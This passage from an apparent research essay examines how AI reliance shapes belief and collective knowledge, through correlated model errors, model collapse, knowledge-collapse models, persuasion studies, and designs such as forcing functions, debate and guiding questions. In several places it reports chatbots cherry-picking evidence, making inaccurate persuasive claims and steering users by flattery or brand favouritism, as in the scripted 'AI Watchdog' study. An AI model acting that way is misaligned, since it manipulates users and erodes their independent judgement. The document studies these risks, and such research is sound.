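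A researcher could test that difference by returning after a month, telling the resident that the police had changed how they recorded collisions, and seeing whether she could tell, without asking the chatbot again, that this weakened the case for the limit. The paper is conceptual and reports no such experiment, so readers can't tell from it how common belief offloading is.

### Questions without an answer key

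The experiments on conspiracy theories and headlines had answer keys, or something close to them, so their results apply fairly directly to checkable disputes, such as how many injury collisions the police recorded. If the resident wrongly believed that the number had risen, an AI could correct her by showing her the log, much as AI corrected people about conspiracy theories.

The conspiracy experiments show that relevant facts can change people's minds, but not that such a change would improve their judgement of whether the limit caused the fall. Of the twelve imaginary studies of 20 mph limits, seven found an effect and five did not. A chatbot could describe only the seven, or only the five, without saying anything false. If people respond as they did in the experiments, either version might persuade them. A fact-checker could rate every sentence in either version as true and miss the problem,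 which is what the chatbot left out.

Researchers could study this without knowing the right answer. They could randomly assign each person to one of three chatbots: one that argues for the limit, one that argues against it, and one that describes all twelve studies. If the first two groups' views moved equally far in opposite directions, that would show a chatbot's choice of evidence could determine what people believed. Researchers could also ask everyone afterwards what the opposing studies had found. People who could describe those findings accurately would be better able to judge the question, whichever side they took.

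The ChatGPT headline experiment also suggests that some people could take "the evidence is mixed" to mean "probably true", as they may have done with ChatGPT's uncertain verdicts. This is a risk on contested causal questions, where "the evidence is mixed" may be the right answer. The inference rests on two false headlines and an old model, so it needs testing on real policy questions.

The experiments that New Atlas describes come closest to testing a question that is still open. Researchers tested a chatbot called DebunkBot on 1,514 people with conspiratorial beliefs about the attempted assassination of Donald Trump in July 2024 or the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. The tests took place shortly after each event, when investigators had released few facts. The chatbot was instructed to admit when there wasn't enough information to reach a conclusion, and the article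 reports that it could still counter the theories. But these were factual questions that investigators might later answer.

The question of what an avoided injury is worth has no such answer, but researchers could still test whether the resident knows what drivers lose under the limit, can state a delivery driver's case in terms he would accept, and can explain why she disagrees. Those abilities matter for judging a contested question, but someone with all of them could vote either way.

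## How individual reliance can narrow what a society knows

A town can get worse at answering a question by vote even as each resident gets better at answering it alone. When people judge separately, they make different mistakes, and a vote cancels many of them out. If they all follow one AI system, they all make the same mistakes, and a vote can't correct them.

### A vote by 101 residents

Suppose 101 residents vote on whether the speed limit reduced collisions, which has a correct answer even if nobody is sure of it. Each resident is right 60 per cent of the time, and their mistakes are independent. If *n* is an odd number of voters and each is right with probability *p*, the majority is right with probability

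Σ C(*n*, *k*) *p*ᵏ (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed from *k* = (*n* + 1)/2 to *k* = *n*.

C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to pick *k* voters out of *n*, so each term is the chance that exactly *k* of the *n* voters are right. For this town, adding the terms from *k* = 51 to *k* = 101 gives about 98 per cent.

Now suppose everyone follows a system that is right 90 per cent of the time. Each resident is far more accurate than before, but they all make the same mistakes, so the town gets one vote in ten wrong instead of one in fifty.

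The group doesn't lose accuracy as soon as a few people start using the system.

| Residents who follow the system | Chance that the majority is right |
|---|---|
| 0 | 98% |
| 5 | 99% |
| 20 | 93% |
| 40 | 90% |
| 101 | 90% |

Five residents who follow the AI system help slightly, because they add well-informed votes and the other 96 residents can usually outvote them when the system is wrong. With 40 followers, the system's answer almost always wins.

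These figures overstate the town's accuracy, because people's mistakes aren't independent. Residents read the same local paper and repeat the same rumours. Suppose each is right 70 per cent of the time on four questions in five, but only 20 per cent of the time on the fifth, which is misleading. Each is still right 60 per cent of the time on average, but the majority now gets nearly all of the ordinary questions right and nearly all of the misleading ones wrong. It is therefore right about 80 per cent of the time, and the town would do better if everyone followed the system.

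So whether shared reliance makes a group less accurate depends on how similar its members' mistakes already were. The formula also needs a correct answer, so it can't show whether a town values an avoided injury correctly. On that question, the danger is that everyone considers the same few points.

### How often AI systems make the same mistakes

Residents use different chatbots, which would protect the town if the chatbots made different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) tested this by measuring how often two models gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong. Some matches happen by chance. On a question with four options, for example, two models that pick wrong answers at random will agree a third of the time. The paper found average agreement of 42 per cent in a collection of test results from Hugging Face and 60 per cent in another called HELM, rates about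 double what its baselines predicted, or higher.

A model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87 per cent of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public link between them. A person who used one to check the other would have learned almost nothing from their agreement.

More accurate models also shared more of their errors. That is worrying if people move towards the best systems, but part of the overlap may come from mistakes in the answer keys. If the key is wrong, two good models will both give the right answer and be marked wrong.

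*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses a different measure on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions. It samples five answers from each model, compares all 25 pairings, and divides the number of pairings in which both models give the same wrong answer by the number in which at least one is wrong. Suppose one model gets 10 questions in 100 wrong, another gets 20 wrong, both are wrong on 8, and they give the same wrong answer on 6 of those 8. The 2025 measure would be 6/8, or 75 per cent. The newer one would be 6/22, or 27 per cent, because it also counts the questions that only one model gets wrong. This makes it closer to what a user comparing two systems needs to know.

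A third test used less familiar material. *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026) asked four models yes-or-no questions about ten features of 300 writing systems, at most 3,000 items in all, and found 172 that all four got wrong. If the errors had been independent and equally likely on every item, each model would have had to be wrong about 49 per cent of the time to produce that many shared errors, which is no better than guessing.

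None of these tests used questions about public policy, on which AI systems do disagree. In the study of fact-checks on X, Grok and Perplexity gave the same verdict on only about half of the posts. Having several systems therefore gives a town some protection, but less than one might expect from the number of brands.

### From what people write to what models learn

*AI Systematically Rewires the Flow of Ideas* (He, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) describes AI as a producer, mediator and receiver of information. A resident who compares the police log with the council report might post her findings online. If she asks a chatbot instead, she may post nothing, or post the chatbot's summary. Later models learn from what is online, so their users get answers based on fewer independent inquiries.

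Researchers have observed parts of this loop. On Stack Overflow, a public question-and-answer website for programmers, the number of questions fell by about a quarter in the six months after ChatGPT's release, relative to comparable sites and to regions where access to ChatGPT was restricted. *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (Kallel and El Louadi, 2026) accepts this as evidence that people reason less in public, but warns that the reasoning may have moved to private chats and company wikis. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) cites a similar pattern on Wikipedia, where people read and wrote less in areas that ChatGPT covers well. It also cites an experiment in which people who used ChatGPT wrote essays that were more alike. That experiment was small, and Kallel and El Louadi consider its evidence on lasting mental effects weak.

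A false claim can pass from papers into AI answers and then into the work of human researchers. *Quo Vadis?* (2026) describes "Bixonimania", an apparently fabricated disease that first appeared in papers by a researcher who doesn't exist. Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity and ChatGPT all repeated it, and so did human researchers who relied on AI output. Marchal and colleagues warn that one AI system may also report such a story and others may take it in and spread it.

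True but unusual information can disappear in the same way. Suppose one text in 100 about the speed limit mentions that the police changed how they record collisions. If a model learns from 100 such texts chosen at random, there is a 37 per cent chance that none of them mentions the change. If the next model learns only from the first model's output, the fact stays lost until a person adds it back. Shumailov and colleagues (2024) showed this kind of loss, called model collapse, in models trained repeatedly on their own output. Developers normally use far more text and include human writing, so the loss should be slower in practice.

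### A model of people and AI changing together

*Human–AI Co-Evolution and Epistemic Collapse* (Wu, Kang and colleagues, 2026) describes the whole loop in three equations. *H* is human cognitive capacity, *Q* is the quality of the data people and models produce, *M* is the models' capability, and *u* is the share of mental work people hand over to the models, from 0 to 1.

Rate of change of *H* = *a*(1 − *u*) − *buH* + *r*₁

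Rate of change of *Q* = *cH* − *dA* + *r*₂

Rate of change of *M* = *eQ* − *fS* + *r*₃

*A* is AI-made content, which grows with use and capability (*A* = *αuM*), and *S* is the synthetic data that later models learn from (*S* = *βA*). The other letters are constants. The three *r* terms represent outside help, such as education for people, curation for data and technical innovation for models.

The paper describes three outcomes. When people hand over little, all three quantities grow. With moderate use and enough outside help, they settle at a stable level. With heavy use and too little help, human capacity and data quality decline, and the models end up producing a narrow range of output. The paper claims that the system moves from growth to decline when *u* passes a critical value.

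The equations don't produce such a tipping point. For any fixed *u* above zero, they have exactly one resting point. The term −*buH* always moves *H* towards it. Disturbances to *Q* and *M* die away if the trace of the system's matrix is negative and its determinant is positive. Here the trace is −*fβαu* and the determinant is *deαu*, so both conditions hold however much people rely on AI. If all the constants are 1 and there is no outside help, the resting points are as follows.

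| Share handed over (*u*) | Human capacity (*H*) | Data quality (*Q*) | Model capability (*M*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 12.00 |
| 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 0.75 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.44 |
| 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The values in every column fall smoothly as reliance increases. The paper's simulation places its threshold where the curve for *Q* bends most, but that bend doesn't show that the system has shifted to a different kind of behaviour.

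The decline follows from the model's assumptions. In the first equation, people gain capacity only from work they do themselves and lose it when they use AI, so *H* has to fall as *u* rises. This doesn't account for the customer support agents who kept part of what they had learned from an AI assistant. The equations also omit the most interesting part of the loop, in which better models lead people to hand over more work, so *M* has no effect on *H*. If *u* rose with *M*, a tipping point might appear. Wu and colleagues present the model as a conceptual framework and have not tested it against data, but some of their predictions are testable, such as that people's writing becomes less varied as they rely more on AI.

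### An economic model of knowledge collapse

In the model by Acemoglu and colleagues, better AI gives people less reason to work through problems themselves. A good decision needs general knowledge, such as how a disease works, and knowledge of the particular case, such as one patient's symptoms. A doctor who works through a difficult case learns about her patient and adds a little to what her profession knows. She benefits from knowing more about her patient, but not noticeably from adding to the profession's knowledge. If an AI system tells her what is wrong with the patient, she has less reason to do the work, and the profession loses her contribution.

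Let *X* be the stock of general knowledge, *N* the information that one generation's pooled effort adds, and *D* the uncertainty that arises because the world keeps changing. In simplified notation, the next generation's stock satisfies

1/*X*(next) = 1/(*X* + *N*) + *D*.

If *D* is 0.1 and *N* is 5, a stock of 5 stays at 5, because new information exactly replaces what goes out of date. If AI leads people to cut their effort so that *N* drops to 2, the stock falls to about 3.6 and stays there.

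The stock of general knowledge can collapse only if effort keeps falling as the stock falls. In the model, this can happen because case-specific work is less useful to people who know less in general. Whether it does depends on the elasticity of effort, which measures how strongly people's effort responds to its reward. An elasticity of 4 means that a 10 per cent smaller reward cuts effort by about a third.

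| Elasticity of effort | Accuracy of the AI | Long-run general knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Below 4 | Any | Settles above zero, but lower the more accurate the AI is |
| Above 4 | Below a threshold | Stays high or falls to zero, depending on the starting stock |
| Above 4 | Above the threshold | Falls to zero from any starting stock |

The number 4 comes from comparing loss and effort when very little knowledge is left. The amount of knowledge lost as the world changes is then proportional to *X*², while the effort people choose is proportional to *X* raised to half the elasticity. If the elasticity is above 4, that exponent is above 2, so effort shrinks faster than the loss it has to replace.

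In this model, more accurate AI always helps the person making today's decision, but beyond some point it can leave later generations worse off. The MIT Stone Center's summary concludes in favor of a drastic remedy, with a temporary moratorium on agentic AI (here, AI that gives advice tailored to each person's case) to let knowledge recover, followed by a permanent cap on the AI's accuracy. The model also supports the less drastic remedy of better sharing what people discover, which raises the stock of knowledge and makes its collapse less likely.

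Nobody has observed a collapse of this kind, and the paper does not estimate the elasticity that determines whether one is possible. The main version of its model also assumes that case-specific knowledge is worthless without general knowledge and that AI adds no general knowledge. If AI generates some general knowledge, the worst outcome in the model is a low stock of it rather than none. Kallel and El Louadi add that people may use the time they save to work on harder problems, which could increase public knowledge. If researchers found that this happens systematically, the argument for collapse would fail.

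Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that the model uses identical generations that never overlap, so the old cannot pass on what they know and nobody is more curious than anyone else. Leaving out differences in curiosity matters a great deal. Suppose a few enthusiasts keep inquiring whatever the reward, and add 0.1 units in each generation where the whole community used to add 5. By the equation above, the stock would settle at about 0.95, nearly a fifth of its original level, with 2 per cent of the original effort. The loss would still be serious, but the enthusiasts would prevent a complete collapse.

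### How the harms could reinforce one another

Yang, Casper and colleagues argue in *AI Epistemic Risks* (2026) that AI can damage a society's ability to form accurate beliefs in three ways: persuasion and manipulation, cognitive offloading, and feedback loops. They think these mechanisms probably amplify one another.

In the town, a resident who has stopped opening links will find it harder to notice when a chatbot's argument leaves out half the evidence. Once she lets the chatbot decide what she believes, she may repeat its argument online. Later models may be trained on her post, and other residents may then meet the same argument from several sources that seem independent, which makes it more persuasive and gives them less reason to check it.

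*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) provides evidence for the first step. When a larger share of a persuader's claims were inaccurate, people were barely more likely to feel that the persuader had lied or made things up (*r* = 0.05). Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. People in these experiments therefore had little defence against false claims, even without a long history of relying on AI.

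That leaves open whether a history of relying on AI makes people easier to persuade. Researchers could assign people to read with or without AI for several months, then have a chatbot make a misleading argument to half of each group. If the argument changed the AI users' views more than the others', offloading would have amplified persuasion. Separate evidence for each mechanism doesn't show that they compound.

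Yang and colleagues also think AI could greatly improve how people form beliefs, though not by default. Yang's co-authors include Costello, Pennycook and Rand, whose experiments used AI to reduce belief in conspiracy theories.

### How AI can widen what people know

AI help makes a group better informed if it gives people evidence they would otherwise have missed without leading them all to the same conclusion. Suppose it raises each of the 101 residents from 60 to 65 per cent accuracy and their mistakes stay independent. The majority would then be right about 99.9 per cent of the time, more often than when each resident was 90 per cent accurate but they all gave the same answer.

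Chatbots could help a town use evidence it would otherwise have ignored and include people who could not have taken part. A Dutch town may have run the best study of 20 mph limits, but until recently nobody at the council could have read it. A chatbot can translate the study in seconds, explain its statistics to someone who left school at sixteen, and read the result aloud to someone who can't see the page. It can also search thousands of old council reports for the one that mentions a change in how the police record collisions.

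The benefit depends on the direction in which information moves between languages. When chatbots answer Hindi questions from English Wikipedia, as they did in the BBC news test, they give Hindi speakers access to English sources, but they may also replace local reporting with what English speakers have written about India. The 172 shared errors about writing systems show that several models can make the same mistakes about subjects that few people write about.

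AI may also add to general knowledge directly. Acemoglu and colleagues acknowledge that it has helped scientists design new proteins. Persuasive chatbots work largely by giving people a lot of information, so they can leave people better informed if the information is true. In the persuasion experiments, some models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, but others were far less accurate.

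On questions of value, AI could help thousands of residents exchange arguments when a meeting has room for only a hundred. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) supports such uses but warns against letting AI produce a consensus that people haven't worked out themselves. Parents and delivery drivers, for example, might accept an AI's compromise without learning why the other side cared.

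### When competing systems preserve diversity

Suppose the residents divide evenly among three systems, each right 90 per cent of the time. If the systems' errors are independent, the majority is right about 97 per cent of the time. If half of each system's errors come from a fault all three share, the figure falls to about 94 per cent. If all their errors are shared, it is 90 per cent, the same as if everyone used one system.

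Competition therefore helps only if the systems draw on different evidence or weigh it differently. Three products built on the same model and search index are closer to one system than to three. The number of people who use each system also matters. If 51 of the 101 residents follow the same system, its answer wins every vote, however many rivals serve the other 50. The company that runs it can then change the result by changing the system's instructions.

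*How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) examines how AI systems should learn from people they have already influenced. In its mathematical model, each person starts with one independent, imperfect piece of information, then repeatedly averages their own belief with the beliefs of the people they listen to. An AI system also averages people's beliefs and reports the result back to them. In the model, the AI does harm if it moves the group's eventual consensus further from the simple average of everyone's original information.

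If the system updates too quickly, it keeps learning from beliefs that it has just shaped. No range of training weights then reliably improves the consensus across different patterns of friendship and AI use, but some ranges do when the system updates slowly enough. Giving extra weight to a minority's views can help when the groups mix fairly well, but it can overcorrect when they are more segregated, so it isn't a reliable fix.

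In every setting the paper considered, smaller systems that each learn from people informed about one topic improved learning compared with having no such system. Replacing them with a single global system made learning worse on at least one topic. In the town, one system might learn about traffic from drivers and engineers, and another about noise from people who live beside the road, so a mistake about traffic wouldn't spread to beliefs about noise.

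This result also depends on assumptions, including that each local system mostly influences its own community and learns from people who know the subject. Everyone in the model eventually agrees, so it measures how accurate the consensus is and can't show whether a minority view would survive. For a minority view to survive, some residents would have to keep finding things out for themselves and publishing them where other people and other systems could use them.

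## Ways of designing AI help that keep people judging

Asking everyone to think harder probably won't be enough to keep some residents finding things out for themselves. Designers can instead change when the AI's help arrives, what it contains, and what the user has to do first. A good remedy should help people reject wrong advice without making them reject right advice, and ideally leave them better at judging without the AI. Few experiments have tested whether people's unaided judgment improves.

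### Answering first, or waiting

Doctors sometimes use checklists or "diagnostic time-outs" to interrupt snap judgements. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three such devices, called cognitive forcing functions, on people working with an AI.

The analysis covered 199 people, who looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI suggested what to swap, but named the wrong ingredient in a quarter of the meals. One forcing design made people answer before they saw the suggestion, then let them change their answer. Another made them wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, and a third showed it only if they clicked a button. In the comparison designs, the suggestion appeared at once with an explanation.

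| Picking the right ingredient | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right, meals where the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing helped people resist wrong suggestions, but their overall accuracy hardly changed. A rough calculation from the table suggests that this is because they did worse with forcing on meals where the AI was right. They were right about 67 per cent of the time on those meals, compared with 72 per cent when they saw the suggestion at once. Forcing therefore lost about five points when the AI was right and gained 19 when it was wrong. At those rates, it improves accuracy only if the AI is wrong more than about one time in five. If the AI were wrong one time in twenty, forcing would lower accuracy by nearly four points. The five-point loss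 may be partly chance, but even a smaller loss could outweigh the gain when the AI is rarely wrong.

None of the three designs clearly worked better than the others, so the experiment doesn't show that answering first works better than waiting. It also doesn't show whether people judged meals better once they no longer had the AI.

Buçinca and colleagues worried that forcing would mostly help people who enjoy hard thinking. When the AI was wrong, those people improved from 2 to 11 per cent on the full task, which included choosing the best replacement, while the improvement for everyone else could have been chance. But both groups got much better at picking the ingredient to replace, so the evidence of unequal benefits is mixed.

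A later test found no benefit from adding a forcing step to a warning. In *AI Watchdog* (2026), 150 people planned a trip and a work presentation with a chatbot scripted to steer them, for example by flattering them or favouring a brand. People followed 71.7 per cent of the steered recommendations when they got no warning, and 53.7 per cent when a monitor warned them during the conversation. A third group got the same warning but also had to write a short reflection, and its results did not differ detectably from those of the group with no warning. Writing may have used up attention that people needed for judging the advice, but the researchers didn't test this. With only 30 people in each group, the study could also have missed a modest benefit.

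The warning worked even though people did not report noticing more manipulation. The paper urges caution here because a monitor that changes people's choices without their noticing could also manipulate them. It therefore recommends that independent auditors check the monitor as well as the chatbot.

AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes a proposal for radiologists to read each scan unaided and record their impression before they see the AI's. The record would show how often the AI changed a radiologist's mind and, later, whether the change was right. The drawback is that a full first reading takes as long as it did without AI.

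### Using AI early or late

*Are We Losing Our Minds to AI?* (Pillay, TIME, 2026) reports that when people had enough time for a task, using AI early worsened their performance, while using it late led them to engage more deeply with opposing views. The underlying study is less clear-cut.

Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026), in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, asked 393 people to play city councillors deciding whether to accept a settlement from a company that had contaminated the water. In return, the city would have to drop its lawsuits. Participants had seven documents of varying quality, including a campaign group's pamphlet and a leaked estimate of the clean-up costs, and either 10 or 30 minutes to write an essay explaining their decision. A chatbot was available for the first third of that time, the last third, all of it, or none of it.

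Whether to accept the settlement offer is a contested question, so the researchers scored participants' essays rather than their decisions. Essays earned points for valid arguments, references to the documents and judgements about which sources to trust, and lost points for errors and made-up information. Afterwards, participants had to recall each document's main idea, rate the documents' relevance, trustworthiness and stance, and say whether eight factual statements were true.

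| Chatbot available | Essay score, 10 minutes | Essay score, 30 minutes | Documents recalled, 30 minutes (of 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First third | 3.80 | 4.51 | 2.23 |
| Throughout | 3.49 | 4.71 | 2.03 |
| Last third | 1.86 | 5.77 | 2.56 |
| Never | 2.75 | 5.76 | 2.99 |

The best time to use the chatbot depended on how long people had, and that overall pattern is unlikely to be due to chance. But among people with 30 minutes, no two groups' essay scores differed significantly. The abstract says early access "impaired" performance, while the results section describes only a trend. The timing of access made little difference to the document ratings or the factual questions, except that among people with 30 minutes, those who had the chatbot throughout judged trustworthiness less accurately than those who never had it.

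Essays written with late access to the chatbot scored no higher than essays written without it, but late access did make them more balanced. If every valid argument was either for or against the offer, the published averages imply that essays contained about 0.4 arguments for the less-supported side without AI and 0.9 with late access. That gain is modest, and people can list an opposing argument without weighing it. One participant asked for pros and cons "to strengthen my argument" only after making a decision and writing the essay.

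When people had only 10 minutes, the group given late access to the chatbot did worst, and 38 per cent of its members made little or no use of it. A councillor with 10 minutes before a vote should probably open the chatbot straight away.

Using AI early in a piece of work may help people do later parts without it. Minnesota Law's *Research Insights* describes a randomised trial in which about 100 law students wrote a memo summarising the law in a set of sources, some of them with AI. All the students then applied that law to a client's problem without AI. Those who had used AI did better on both tasks, although the researchers had predicted that they would do worse on the second.

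A commenter on Leiter Reports' *Does AI degrade human comprehension and reasoning?* (2026) objected that students without AI may have been too rushed to absorb the material. One of the researchers replied that the sources ran to only 12 pages, that pre-testing had shown 75 minutes to be enough, and that the students had a financial incentive to do well. He thinks AI helped students understand the law, but acknowledges that the tasks were artificially well structured, which may be one reason it helped. Using AI early in a task may do less harm when it is limited to a narrow job such as summarising than when people can also use it while they form an opinion, but neither experiment tested this.

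In the last stage, all the students revised their second memo with AI. Weaker memos improved, while stronger ones sometimes got worse. Minnesota Law suggests that AI replaced careful thinking in these cases. But an unusually high mark is often partly luck, so some of the best memos would probably have scored lower the second time anyway. A group that revised without AI would have helped separate the two explanations.

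### Explanations, sources and confidence displays

Buçinca and colleagues cite evidence that people often treat the mere presence of an explanation as a sign of competence, which can make them more likely to accept wrong advice. Explanations should instead help people spot bad advice, because they can look for flaws in the reasoning. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) describes earlier research showing that explanations and clickable sources both influence how much users trust an AI.

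The same paper cites a finding that explanations reduce blind acceptance only if they make checking the advice easier or more worthwhile than trusting it. Suppose the chatbot tells the resident that lower speeds give drivers more time to react. That sounds plausible whether or not collisions fell, so it doesn't help her check the figure. A link to the police log page with the counts, 30 collisions before the change and 24 after, could cut her check from ten minutes to one. If a mistake would lead to an hour of apologies and corrections, a one-minute check is worth making even if the chatbot is wrong only one time in fifty.

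In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) tested ways of showing people that an AI might be wrong. Their 400 participants answered two logic questions from a law school entrance test and estimated the number of beans in two jars. They answered first alone and then again after seeing advice from GPT-4o, which was sometimes wrong. They could earn a bonus both times. Some saw the advice with a disclaimer urging them to verify it, some saw it with uncertain words highlighted, and some got a hint that left out the final answer.

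These measures could reduce people's acceptance of wrong advice, but generally made them reject good advice too. Only the disclaimer improved appropriate reliance, and only on the logic questions. Highlighting had the least effect. It marks words the model was unsure of, which may not be in the claims most likely to be false. For example, a chatbot might be about equally likely to write "fell" or "dropped", but almost certain to write "by a fifth" because many web pages repeat that wrong figure.

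Participants were also poor judges of their own choices. In some cases, their confidence rose more after they wrongly followed or rejected the advice than after they chose well.

### Hearing the case for each side

A chatbot could also present the best case for each side and leave the decision to the user. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tried this with 68 people in the United States, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. They rated factual claims as true or false before and after an exchange with AI. One claim was that homemade cloth masks block fewer viral particles than surgical ones.

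In the debates, two copies of GPT-4o argued opposite sides over three rounds, and the judge could question both. In the other sessions, a single GPT-4o adviser argued for a side chosen at random, so it was wrong about half the time. Each format had 448 sessions, which lasted about 11 minutes on average.

Debate raised the judges' accuracy from 63.2 to 70.1 per cent, while accuracy with the single adviser fell from 61.4 to 60.0 per cent. For judges with mainstream views, final accuracy was 15 percentage points higher after a debate than after hearing one adviser. For sceptical judges, the advantage was 4.7 points, which could be due to chance. Judges' confidence also matched their accuracy better after debates, with a Brier score of 0.231 compared with 0.335. But 0.231 is only slightly better than the 0.25 a judge would get by always giving a probability of 50 per cent.

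A single adviser that is wrong half the time is also a weak comparison for debate. According to the paper's detailed results, judges were right about 84 per cent of the time when the adviser argued for the correct answer and 37 per cent when it argued against it. At those rates, a single adviser would lead to better judgements than debate if it was right more than about 70 per cent of the time. If it was right 90 per cent of the time, judges would be right about 79 per cent of the time. Debate is therefore most useful when nobody knows how reliable the adviser is, or when it may have a reason to mislead.

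Earlier evidence on AI debaters was less favourable. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), judges were right 84 per cent of the time after debates between people and 74 per cent after hearing one human adviser. When AI systems took those roles, judges were right 78 per cent of the time after debates and 80 per cent after hearing one adviser, which was not a significant difference. The AI debaters quoted much less evidence than the people did and tended to repeat themselves, though newer systems may do so less.

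People who favour debate hope that a false case is harder to defend than to expose. That may not be true if the better case takes longer to explain. The chatbot's claim that collisions fell by a fifth fits in one sentence, but explaining why a fall from 30 to 24 could be chance takes a paragraph. If the judge can't check a disputed fact, she may believe whichever debater sounds surer. The experiments with expert human persuaders suggest that accuracy would give the better case little advantage.

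Debate also can't reveal evidence that neither side has found. If both systems miss the appendix about how the police record collisions, the judge will hear two fluent cases built on the same faulty numbers. And giving both sides equal time can make a settled question look open. Among the judges with mainstream views, about 13 per cent of initially right answers were wrong after a debate, although 43 per cent of initially wrong answers became right.

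Researchers can test whether skill or evidence decides a debate by running it twice and having the two systems swap sides. If different judges keep choosing the same system whichever side it argues, they are probably responding to its skill.

Rahman and colleagues also had GPT-4o judge the debates while playing people with the same backgrounds and beliefs as the human judges. It was right up to 78.5 per cent of the time, compared with 70.1 per cent for the people. So on claims with a known answer, replacing the human judges with GPT-4o would have improved accuracy. The case for keeping them has to rest on other reasons, such as maintaining their skill, keeping people accountable for the judgments, or deciding value questions that have no known answer.

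### Questions in place of answers

Hints leave the last step to the user. In Bo and colleagues' experiment, hints made people better, on both tasks, at relying on themselves when the AI was wrong, but people needed significantly more time. *AI Watchdog* cites a 2023 study by Danry and colleagues in which people judged logic more accurately when an AI phrased its explanations as questions than when it stated them.

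The best evidence about how people do once AI help is removed comes from Bastani and colleagues' school trial, where students who had used a guided AI tutor did as well in an exam without AI as students who had never used it. In Rani and colleagues' month-long study, guiding questions were correlated with better judgement of new fakes, but this could easily be chance.

Questions work only if the user has something to reason from. The resident can't work out the number of collisions herself, so the chatbot should tell her. It could then ask how much the number usually changes from year to year. She might need help answering that too, but she would at least know that the question mattered.

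### Regular practice without AI

Airlines have faced a similar problem with autopilots. In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration warned that continuous use of automated flight systems could weaken pilots' ability to recover an aircraft quickly when something goes wrong. It encouraged, but did not require, airlines to let pilots fly by hand in suitable conditions, such as when their workload was low.

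The town's traffic engineer could do something similar. The chatbot now handles 36 routine evaluations each year. He could read a random six of them himself and write down his verdict on each before opening the summary. He would see ordinary evaluations again, and the council would get a small check on the chatbot.

But he would get less feedback than a pilot, who soon sees whether the aircraft is on course. If the chatbot was wrong on one evaluation in twenty, it would have about a 74 per cent chance of getting all six summaries right, so he could go a year without catching an error. A colleague could plant errors, for instance by removing the comparison streets from an old report and seeing whether he noticed.

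Zhi and colleagues recommend periodic practice without AI, but they did not test it. How much practice people need depends partly on whether they lose a skill or only the incentive to use it. Sam Gilbert, a researcher quoted by Pillay, doubts that AI will cause widespread deskilling. He points out that maps reduced people's incentive to memorise routes but not their ability to do so. If he is right, an experienced engineer may need only an occasional reason to work without AI. In the same article, Buçinca worries that AI is "killing the path to become an expert". A graduate who has never read an evaluation alone would need to practise on many more than six a year.

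### AI in public deliberation

Citizens' assemblies usually have between 50 and 200 members, partly because they need facilitators, a venue and money to pay people for their time. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* proposes that AI take over some of the work so that thousands can take part, with people still making the decisions. The AI could prompt people to reflect when they first encounter a divisive topic, group and summarise their comments, translate between languages and keep discussions civil.

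Some online platforms already add useful friction by limiting how often one person can comment, or by asking people to engage with others' views before adding their own. The second rule resembles cognitive forcing, except that people have to consider one another's opinions before they can post.

Summaries are the riskiest part, because language models tend to underrepresent minority views. If 15 of 1,000 comments on the speed limit came from wheelchair users who found the roads easier to cross, a summary of the "main themes" might leave those comments out. The council could link every theme to the original comments and ask contributors whether the summary had missed their point.

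There is good evidence that people learn about policy and change their views in well-run forums with human facilitators. Researchers still have to show that the same happens when an AI facilitates thousands of people at once. The paper also argues that AI should make information easier to find but should not speed up the slow work of understanding other people. An AI designed this way may be difficult to sell.

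### Why users and providers may reject friction

In Buçinca and colleagues' experiment, participants found the forcing designs more complex than the ones that showed the AI's suggestion immediately. Participants who liked and trusted the AI more also tended to do worse when it was wrong. A company that chose its design by user preference could therefore end up with the one that misled users most.

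Users may have good reason to dislike friction. Suppose every answer comes with a 30-second wait, and the wait reduces acceptance of wrong answers by 16 percentage points, the average for the forcing designs. If one answer in four is wrong, the user waits about 12 minutes for each mistake she avoids. If one in fifty is wrong, she waits more than two and a half hours. It makes more sense to reserve friction for questions where mistakes can do serious harm. A chatbot might ask for a resident's own view before telling her whether a policy worked, but tell her right away when the council collects the bins.

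Providers have even less reason to add it. They may lose impatient users to faster rivals, while much of the benefit of better-informed voters goes to other people. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* warns that users may prefer being validated to being challenged. ChatGPT has a study mode that asks guiding questions, but users have to turn it on, and those who would benefit most may be the least likely to do so.

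Satisfaction surveys won't reveal a decline in users' critical thinking. In Zhi and colleagues' experiment, people in different groups rated their own critical thinking nearly the same, even where their performance differed. Zhi and Lee (2026) recommend combining structured tests with logs of what people do while using the AI.

A fuller evaluation could randomly assign people to use one of two versions of a chatbot, or no chatbot, for a month. A week later, everyone would judge new material alone. The evaluators would separately report satisfaction, time spent, accuracy when the AI was right, accuracy when it was wrong, and unaided accuracy. Suppose users rated the first version 4.6 out of 5 and the second 3.9, but first-version users later got 58 per cent of the answers right on their own and second-version users got 67 per cent. A provider might prefer the first version and a school the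 second, and a single combined score would hide this trade-off between satisfaction and unaided accuracy. For questions of value, evaluators could score how people use sources and how well they understand opposing arguments, much as Zhi and colleagues did.

### Which remedies have the best evidence

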